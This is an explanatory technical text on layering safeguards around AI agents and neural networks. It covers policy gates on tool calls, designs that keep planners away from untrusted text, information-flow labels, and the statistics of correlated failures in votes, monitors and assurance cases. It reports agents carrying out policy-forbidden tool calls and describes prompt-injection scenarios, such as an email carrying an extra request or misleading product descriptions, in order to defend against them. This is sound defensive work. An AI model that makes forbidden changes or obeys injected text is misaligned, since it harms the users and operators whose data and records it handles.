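Restricting a model's permissions limits the damage it can do when it takes the wrong action. A booking assistant should have no more access to calendars than its user has, so that it cannot reveal a colleague's appointments to someone who is not allowed to see them. Engineers also have to consider combinations of permissions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant that can only find and move files could still put a confidential file on a public network drive.

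### Checking each action with ordinary code

A format check can confirm that a cancellation names a real booking, but not that the fare allows cancellation. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this problem in a simulated airline help desk. Its tools carry out any well-formed change, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. The researchers added four *gates*, small programs that each enforce one rule:

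1. The gate intercepts a tool call that would change the database.
2. It compares the call with the rule and the current records.
3. It either lets the call through or returns a reason for the rejection, so the model can try something else.

With GPT-4o mini, an older, inexpensive model, the gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%. A larger repeat with new seeds showed almost the same gain. Without the gates, 78% of failures left a wrong record and produced no error message, so an operator would have had no reason to investigate. With GPT-5.2, the gates raised the share of successful runs from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

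One gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, produced nearly all of the benefit and made no mistakes in 161 blocks. Only 5% of another gate's blocks were justified, so engineers need to test each gate separately. Even with the gates, only 33.1% of runs succeeded on the tasks where a gate intervened, because blocking a wrong action does not lead the model to the right one. If a gate crashes, it lets the call through. This avoids needless blocks in a benchmark, but a system whose failures matter should block the call instead.

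In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write the whole policy in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and check every tool call against it. Five models each carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. Task success did not change significantly when the guard explained each rejection. The guarantee covers only the policy as written in Lean, so a mistake in translating a company's rules would go undetected.

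Ordinary code is also fast. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that compiles written policies into checks that take microseconds. In the same study, having a second language model read the dialogue before each change made the simulations take 74% longer. The compiled checks use only facts from tool results and the user's messages, so a claim by the model that a customer has confirmed a payment has no effect on them.

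Some rules restrict the order of actions. The policies in *Sapien* (2026) define permitted sequences of calls, and a call goes ahead only if it continues one of them. For example, an invoice policy could require the agent to look up the customer, fetch one invoice and send one message, in that order. A second message would be blocked, even if it looked harmless by itself.

Keeping rules outside the model also makes them easier to correct. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) suggests releasing small, versioned updates to a separate safety component instead of retraining the model that proposes actions. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that they cannot yet provide evidence for all the intended uses.

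### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They describe six design patterns and discuss them in ten case studies, judging usefulness and security by argument rather than measurement.

| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still affect |
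|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list and does not read the results | The choice of action, if the user's own request is untrusted |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any data | The contents of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as "yes" or "no" | The answer about that document |
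| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before anything reads the data | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The action chosen before the removal |

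Suppose an employee asks an assistant to "send the invoice to the address in this email", and the email comes from a customer. A system that combines the measures could handle the request as follows.

1. The planning model receives the request but not the text of the email. It writes a short program that extracts the address, fetches the invoice and sends it.
2. Ordinary code confirms that the program uses only the tools permitted for this task.
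3. A reading model without tools receives the email and has to return one address. The code rejects any output that is not an email address.
4. The code stores the address in a variable. The planning model can refer to the variable by name but never sees what it contains.
5. Before sending, the code compares the address with those on file for the customer. If it finds a match, it sends the invoice. Otherwise, it shows the employee the address and its source, and waits for approval.

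If the email also contains a request for other documents, the planning model never reads that request, and no step in the program would send the documents. The reading model can still pick the wrong address. If the email mentions the customer's sales office and accounts department, and both addresses are on file, the invoice may go to the sales office even though every check passes.

The design works here because the employee has already said what to do. If the request were "do what this email asks", the planning model could not write the program without knowing what the email contained.

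The check in step 5 can also use labels that follow data through the system, a method called *information-flow control*. Labels record whether data came from a trusted source and who may read it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his emails, which include sales figures from Priya and a question from Marco, who may not see the figures. After the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are

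$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}.$$

The system therefore does not send the reply to Marco automatically. It does not need to work out whether the reply mentions sales, but it would also stop a reply that contained nothing confidential.

### What the separation costs

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which uses the code-then-execute pattern. The planning model writes the whole program in advance, and an interpreter runs it and limits where data may go. FIDES, a related system from Microsoft, plans one action at a time. It hides untrusted results in variables. The planner may open a variable, but doing so tightens the restrictions on its later actions.

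A system can guarantee that untrusted data cannot trigger a consequential action, provided that the labels and policies are correct and the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that this protection reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The paper cites the CaMeL and FIDES papers jointly for this figure, so it is not a result for CaMeL alone.

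Kolluri and colleagues consider the usual comparison unfair. It counts a blocked action as a failure for the protected agent but lets the ordinary agent act without approval, whereas real products often ask a person to approve each consequential action. They therefore also counted approvals, and they built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. The table shows their results with the model o3-mini.

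| Design | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, with approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and policy checks added | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But the user then vouches for everything in the email, including anything they overlooked.

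No attack succeeded in the AgentDojo comparison, partly because the researchers assumed that people would reject every harmful action shown to them. A second benchmark, WASP, tested the protection without human approval. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and website, but never diverted Prudentia. However, the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent could do both without reading any untrusted text.

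The loss of utility varies among other 2026 systems. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that keeps data from one request to the next. Information-flow control cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 0.0% for the type of attack tested, but completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. *APPA* (2026), which has a corresponding author at the company Archestra, describes a system that looks for a permitted way to continue when a task is blocked. It kept 64.2% to 91% utility on a different set of tasks, with no successful attack observed in 1,320 guarded runs. The 3/n formula would give an upper bound of 0.23% on the success rate of attacks like those tested, but a real attacker can choose other kinds.

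Labels make a system less useful because they spread. Once an agent has read confidential data, everything it writes may count as confidential. Gregory and colleagues simulated this with five agents that shared tasks of 20 tool calls. When four of the calls involved sensitive data, routing messages through other agents instead of sending them directly raised the share of calls with a sensitive label by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Dividing the work among more agents slowed the spread, but 20 agents have 190 possible connections to monitor, compared with ten for five agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. No arrangement stopped the spread completely, so a system also needs a safe way to relax labels.

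Planning in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this work by having the planner prepare for many possible screens. The average plan contained about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Making several independent attempts at a task improved the results, but this helps a user only if something can identify the successful attempt. A fixed plan limits which actions are possible, but misleading content on the screen can still make the reading model answer a question wrongly, so that the program takes the wrong branch.

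### Experimental support in products

By May 2026, Microsoft had added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software package for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). Developers label their data sources and state what each tool accepts. Before a tool runs, the framework checks the labels and can block a call that breaks a policy or ask a person to decide. The feature is experimental, and it treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. This means a forgotten label removes protection without warning. Treating such data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work, and Microsoft has asked developers for their views on that change.

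GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal, and the server that connects agents to GitHub also have experimental support for this approach. The server labels material from public code repositories as untrusted and material from private ones as confidential. An agent that has read both cannot post to a public page without a check. According to Microsoft, the assistant enforces policies for only some of the server's tools and does not yet cover other servers. Microsoft does not report in either post how often the protection fails or blocks legitimate work in actual use.

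### Permitted actions that are still wrong

These measures control where data goes and which actions are possible, but they do not ensure that the model interprets the task correctly. Kolluri and colleagues say that their checks do not address invented facts or misread requests, so people may still have to approve some actions for reasons other than security. As with false alarms, people are more likely to read each approval request if there are fewer of them, but this helps only if the remaining requests include the dangerous actions.

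Untrusted data can also influence a decision without containing an instruction. An agent that ranks products has to read their descriptions, and *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes that they can sway the ranking even if the model never mistakes them for commands. A format check would not catch this, because a skewed ranking can still be correctly formatted. Map-reduce limits the effect by having a separate model score each product, but a misleading description can still raise its own product's score.

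Policies are incomplete because people write them in everyday language. "Don't commit untested code" leaves open which tests count and whether they must run again after a small edit. *ActPlane* (2026) describes this gap between vague intentions and the specific actions a computer can check. It has agents write the precise rules, such as requiring a successful test run before a commit. The computer enforces such a rule reliably, but the agent that wrote it may have misunderstood what the developers meant.

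A general rule would have caught the deletion of the backup folder only if someone had thought to protect restore points. For such cases, He and Yu propose a vote among several models, which helps only if the models do not share a misunderstanding. Engineers can sometimes make the action reversible instead. The system could keep deleted files for 30 days, or save an email as a draft until someone has read it. This restores some of the protection that a fallback controller gives a machine, but it takes extra storage or delays the action.

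Strict designs also give up some of the flexibility that led engineers to choose a language model. *Twin Agent* (2026) observes that systems such as CaMeL often lose much of their usefulness and need hand-made workflows or policies for particular tasks. If a company sends thousands of similar invoices, writing those policies may be worthwhile, though a conventional program might then do most of the job. For varied requests that depend on the contents of an email, engineers can let the model read freely and prepare a draft, then have a person decide whether to send it.

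## Judging whether the layers fail together

A vote among several language models would have saved the backup folder only if most of them had understood its name. Every design that relies on a second component has a similar weakness, because the second component must work when the first one fails. Testing each component separately cannot show whether the second will work in those cases.

### How shared errors affect a vote

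Suppose three networks answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong on 1% of inputs, and the system takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the chance that two or three of them err on the same input is

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003 = 0.03\%.$$

Now suppose that 30% of each network's errors occur on inputs that all three get wrong. These inputs make up 0.3% of the total, and the majority is wrong on all of them. Each network's other errors, on 0.7% of inputs, are independent and add about $3 \times 0.007^2 \approx 0.015\%$. The majority is therefore wrong on about 0.3% of inputs, about ten times as often as with independent errors. The vote still removes two-thirds of a single network's errors, but adding a hundred more networks with the same weakness could remove at most the 0.015% that comes from independent errors. In *State-dependent error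 correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) derive a floor of this kind on the error rate for majority votes of any size.

The best voting rule depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If missing a pedestrian is worse than braking unnecessarily, the car can brake when any one of the three networks reports a pedestrian, rather than waiting for a majority, though this can produce up to three times as many false alarms as a single network. Li and Hai tested this idea on 174,384 votes by 28 language models. Setting the number of approvals required according to the harm from each kind of error cut the loss by about 13% compared with a majority vote, even when they assumed that the models' errors were independent. Their full method, which also allows for shared errors, cut it by 15.7%.

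No rule for combining networks' outputs can recover an answer that none of the networks gives. Nagao and Machida (2026) use this fact in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* to calculate performance limits before choosing a rule. In their example, two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle, and neither finds a dog. Any sensible way of combining them gets between one-third and two-thirds of the objects right. The upper limit may be unreachable because the rule cannot determine which detector is right about the bicycle.

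### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers met this problem in conventional software long before they used neural networks. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. The programs decided whether radar reflections came from a threatening object. Each had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million test cases.

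The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two tests eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when the computer keeps few digits. Others remembered only one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification.

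Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 90% of inputs never cause a failure, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on each remaining input. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs overall, but two programs fail together on $0.1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1\%$ of inputs, ten times the 0.01% that independence would give. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) credits Eckhardt and Lee with the theoretical result that engineers cannot assume independence as a matter of principle.

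Voting would still have helped. According to the published counts, at least two of three randomly chosen programs failed on an average of 37 of the million tests, compared with 702 for a single program. Voting would therefore have reduced failures 19-fold, but the reduction would have been more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring what share of the expected improvement voting achieves. The measure would give a seemingly excellent 95% for single tests in this experiment, even though failures were 34 times as frequent as independence would predict. A reviewer should therefore ask for the failure rate itself.

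Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other applications, and their programs had at most 1,004 lines. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, but their arguments don't change the count of 1,255. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misrepresenting the experiment.

### Different data, designs and sensors

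A *correlation* measures how strongly two networks' failures go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the networks always fail on the same inputs. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, use it to calculate how often two networks fail together. If each fails with probability $p$ and the correlation is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho \, p(1-p).$$

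With $p = 1\%$ and $\rho = 0.3$, both layers fail together in 0.31% of uses. A much smaller correlation matters when failures are rarer. If two networks each fail once in 1,000 uses, a correlation of 0.01 raises their joint failures from 1 to 11 in a million uses.

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers and varied what the two had in common. Giving the two different designs, or setting their starting weights in different ways, barely changed the correlation. Training them on separate images lowered it, but those networks were also less accurate. The last column of the table gives the formula's results for the published figures.

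| Task | Training images | Accuracy of each network | Correlation of errors | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | Shared | 91.2% | 0.71 | 6.5% |
| Handwritten letters | Separate | 89.7% | 0.58 | 6.5% |
| Small photographs | Shared | 72.3% | 0.73 | 22% |
| Small photographs | Separate | 66.1% | 0.66 | 26% |

The lower correlation did not reduce the number of joint failures. Some of the decrease in correlation came from extra errors that only one network made, which do not help the system. Training the networks specifically to fail on different inputs could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it also made the individual networks worse. Engineers should therefore compare how often the networks fail together, and use the correlation only to understand why.

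The correlation also depended on how confident the networks were. It was 1.0 in every arrangement for the one-eighth of letters on which they were most confident, though this figure may be based on few errors. For the one-eighth on which they were least confident, it was between 0.25 and 0.45. Two confident networks that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

Different sensors are more promising. Gottschalk and colleagues gave each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, which reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more than their other methods did, though the errors were still far from independent. They did not test physically different sensors, which might do better. For example, radar still works in darkness that blinds a camera, although heavy rain can impair both.

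Showing that two networks are nearly independent takes about as much data as testing the complete system. Suppose they are allowed to fail together at most once in a million uses. If independence were certain, about 3,700 failure-free tests of each network would be enough, since each would need a failure rate of only 1 in 1,000. But at that rate, the correlation between their failures must be no higher than about 0.001, and the random error in a measured correlation is roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ tests. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, confirming this takes about 2.7 million tests, compared with 3 million for testing the pair directly. Butler and Finelli at NASA likewise concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments on conventional software cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail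 independently at very high reliability.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models may make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested for shared errors in more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten possible answers, the figures were 42% and 13%.

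Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Engineers who pick the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore get less diversity than they expect. Different company names also don't guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two.

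Later studies express the loss as a number of *effective votes*. For $n$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when we would expect fewer than one such question if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may reflect ambiguous sentences.

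The effective number varies between tasks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 rough numerical estimates from different models were worth 1.65 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models that judged other models' answers, which the formula converts to about 3.5 independent votes. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models.

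A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so their votes could easily outweigh those of a correct minority.

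Several other ways of adding variety have worked less well than hoped. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving copies of one model different strategies for mathematical problems did not produce the hoped-for independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging model. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes one vote per model family, so that a family with many members can't dominate. This makes sense if models in the same family share more errors than models from different families, as Kim and colleagues found, but the estimation study could not distinguish the two.

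A panel of models did better in He and Yu's own test scenarios. The models had different roles, and some had a veto. The panel approved 0.3% of unsafe actions, while a single model approved 18.5%. Whether a panel helps evidently depends on the task and the voting rule, so engineers need to test it on their own application. Hossain and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of trusted examples, using them to find shared mistakes, and choosing the voting method before applying it to new data. A programmed check that reads the relevant database record may add more independence than another model, because it does not have to interpret the same text.

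### A network and its monitor

A monitor protects the system only from the failures it detects, so the rate that remains is

$$P(\text{undetected failure}) = P(\text{network fails}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{network fails}).$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If a network fails hazardously once in 1,000 uses and the monitor misses 5% of those failures, 5 in every 100,000 uses result in an undetected failure. If the monitor misses half of them, the rate is 50 in 100,000, ten times as high.

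A monitor can detect 95% of the cases in its own tests and still miss half of the network's failures in service. Suppose engineers tested it on foggy and blurred images and it detected 95% of them. In service, half of the network's failures involve such images, and the other half involve ordinary-looking images, of which the monitor detects only 5%. It then misses $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.95 = 50\%$ of all failures.

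The correlation that causes this can be too small to attract attention. If the monitor is blind to a fraction $q$ of all inputs, the general form of Gottschalk and colleagues' formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = pq + \rho \sqrt{p(1-p) \, q(1-q)}.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.05$, a correlation of only 0.065 gives 5 joint failures in 10,000 uses. Because the network fails so rarely, the monitor can miss a large share of its failures while the correlation stays close to zero.

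Engineers therefore have to test the monitor on real failures of this particular network. They need about 60 failures, with none missed, to show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 5% of failures (the 3/n rule). A network that fails once in 1,000 uses needs about 60,000 uses to produce that many. Engineers can create failures faster by damaging images, but the result applies only to that kind of damage.

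If the monitor misses a share $m$ of failures and hands the rest over to a fallback controller that fails in a share $f$ of takeovers, the hazard rate becomes $p\,[m + (1-m)f]$. With $m = 5\%$ and $f = 1\%$, it is about 6 in 100,000. $f$ must be estimated under the conditions in which the network tends to fail, since these may be hard for the fallback too.

### Looking for common causes

In the runway example, snow could make both the camera network and the satellite-based monitor fail, although they share no sensor. Snow can hide the centre line from the network, and the monitor then stops the aircraft. The calculation assumed a deceleration of 2 m/s². If the snow also reduces this to 1 m/s², the stopping distance grows from 35 m to 60 m, and the sideways drift at 5° from 3.1 m to 5.2 m. The monitor begins to brake at a measured offset of 14.4 m, when the true offset could be 16.4 m. The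 aircraft could therefore stop 21.6 m from the centre line, with a wheel about 2 m past the edge of the pavement.

Engineers can search for such causes by listing everything each layer depends on and looking for items that appear more than once. The table shows this analysis for the aircraft.

| Shared item | How it could defeat two layers | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Snow hides the line and lengthens braking | Set the braking point for snow, or exclude snow from the operating domain |
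| Survey map | The map supplies the network's training labels and the monitor's pavement edges, so one error affects both | Check the map with separate measurements |
| Computer or power supply | One fault stops the network and the monitor | Use separate hardware, and brakes that apply when the monitor's signal stops |
| Requirements | Both teams misunderstand which part of the pavement can bear the aircraft | Have someone outside both teams compare the requirement with the actual runway |
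| Maintenance | A technician loads settings for the wrong airport into both | Have each component check its settings against a different source |

A newer risk is that programmed layers can fail together because language models wrote their code. Adelard expects commercial products to contain more and more of this code. If two suppliers use similar models, a limiter bought from one and a fallback bought from the other may contain the same mistake. Buyers should ask how each supplier wrote and checked its code.

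### Setting out the argument

An assurance case records why the engineers believe the layers together are good enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds such cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, *evidence* is anything, such as a test result, that establishes a fact, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. The paper provides reusable templates for all three, as well as patterns for recurring problems, such as updating a model.

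Suppose the top claim for the system above is that it causes harm at most once in 10,000 uses. The argument for this claim is the formula $p\,[m + (1-m)f]$, which gives 6 in 100,000 if each supporting claim holds. The figures are illustrative. The assumptions have their own column so that a reviewer can challenge them.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The network fails hazardously at most once in 1,000 uses | 60 failures in 80,000 representative test uses | Conditions in service match the test, and the weights do not change |
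| The monitor misses at most 5% of those failures | It detected all 60 | Future failures resemble these 60 |
| The fallback fails in at most 1% of takeovers | 300 successful takeovers in conditions that defeat the network | Braking is no worse than in the tests |
| No single fault or condition disables two layers in some other way | A search for common causes, with tests of each remedy | The installed system matches the design |

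Engineers can be about 95% confident in each of the first three claims, but the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%. To be 95% confident in all three together, they need stronger evidence for each. The monitor, for instance, would have to detect about 80 failures without a miss instead of 60.

Dividing the claim has not reduced the amount of testing the monitor needs. No failure went undetected in the same 80,000 uses, so the 3/n rule directly limits the rate of undetected failures to about 4 in 100,000. The separate claims are useful because they show which assumption supports each number and which evidence becomes invalid when something changes. For example, if the monitor missed half of the network's failures, the system would exceed its target by a factor of about five.

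For tasks without agreed right answers, Lee and colleagues include arguments based on comparison, such as a claim that the system is no worse than the one it replaces. They also warn that the older system may never have received formal certification. In that case, the comparison shows that the risk has not increased, but not that the earlier risk was acceptable.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who has little time should concentrate on the assumptions that connect the layers:

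1. **What event does the top claim limit, and over what period?** "99.9% accurate" gives neither the harm nor the number of opportunities for it.
2. **How many real failures of this network did the monitor face?** A detection rate for artificially damaged images does not answer the question.
3. **Where would the system fail first if conditions got worse?** The answer should name a condition and include a test of all the layers in that condition, not separate tests in good weather.
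4. **What do the supposedly independent components share?** The list should include data, labels, suppliers and maintenance as well as hardware.
5. **Which assumption would raise the risk most if it were false?** The team should have recalculated the result with a worse value.
6. **Did anyone use the final test data to choose a network, threshold or voting rule?** If so, the results are probably too favourable.
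7. **What does the system do when the voters disagree or the monitor stops working?** "It alerts the operator" is incomplete without the time the operator has and the action available.
8. **Which version of each component produced the evidence?** The reviewer should be able to match it to the installed software and weights.

If the team cannot answer the second question, the reviewer can still accept the system by giving the monitor no credit. The remaining layers then have to meet the target alone.

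### Signs that an assumption has failed

If the claims above are true, 100,000 uses will produce on average 100 hazardous network failures, of which the monitor will miss 5. If later investigation finds 12 missed failures, the claims are probably false, because if they were true, 12 or more would occur less than 1% of the time. If the first missed failure reveals a cause that is likely to recur, the team should act without waiting for 12.

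Missed failures are hard to find because they raise no alarm. If engineers check a random 1% of the uses without an alarm, they will find only about 1% of the missed failures. Missed failures are much more common among near misses, cases that operators corrected, and cases where a separate sensor disagreed.

A drop in alarms can be as significant as a rise. If a monitor normally flags 5% of ordinary inputs and suddenly flags almost none, it may have stopped working. If two networks used to disagree on some inputs and now always agree, they may be receiving a frozen image, or someone may have installed the same network twice. Engineers should record the normal range of alarm and disagreement rates during testing and decide in advance what to do if the rates in service fall outside it.

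Engineers should also record the physical quantities behind the calculations. If the aircraft's measured deceleration falls below the assumed 2 m/s² during an ordinary stop, the braking calculation is wrong even though nothing dangerous happened. The operator can then lower the speed limit or stop using the system in those conditions while the engineers recalculate.

### What to redo after retraining

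Suppose a network has 100 hazardous failures in 100,000 uses, its monitor misses 5 of them, and retraining halves the failures to 50. If the monitor was already detecting all the failures that disappeared, it still misses the same 5. Its miss rate has risen from 5% to 10%, and the system is no safer. If the retrained network fails on different inputs and the monitor misses 20% of those failures, undetected failures double from 5 to 10, although the network itself has improved. After retraining, engineers therefore have to repeat any measurement that depends on which inputs make the network fail.

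| Evidence | What to do after retraining the network |
|---|---|
| Failure rate | Measure it again on data that nobody used for training or selection |
| Formal proofs and stored corrections | Repeat them for the new weights |
| Properties built into the structure | Keep the argument, but recalculate any bound that depends on the weights |
| Monitor | Measure its misses on the new network's failures, and rebuild it first if it reads the network's internal values |
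| Vote | Measure again how often the new network fails together with the others |
| Learned modules that use the output | Test them again, and retrain them if necessary |
| Programmed limiter | Keep the evidence if the output's meaning, units and timing are unchanged |
| Switching rule and fallback | Keep the proof if the physical model, sensors and timing are unchanged, but measure takeovers again |

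Inputs that the old network got wrong are useful for checking whether a fault has returned. They cannot count towards the new network's failure rate, because engineers chose them for their difficulty and may have added them to the training data.

Before giving the new network control, engineers can run it in *shadow mode*, where it receives real inputs but cannot affect the system. Herd and colleagues suggest using this to collect field evidence. Shadow mode is good for finding disagreements with the old network, but for a network that steers, it has the same limit as replaying recordings, so the team also needs to test the complete system.

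Lee and colleagues point out that an application may depend on a language model that its supplier changes without notice, which undermines approval of a fixed version. The operator should obtain a version that the supplier agrees not to alter, and record its identifier with the evidence. If the supplier offers no such version, the operator can run a fixed set of test requests every day, but these tests may miss a change that affects only rare inputs. The safety claim must then depend on limits that hold whatever the model produces.
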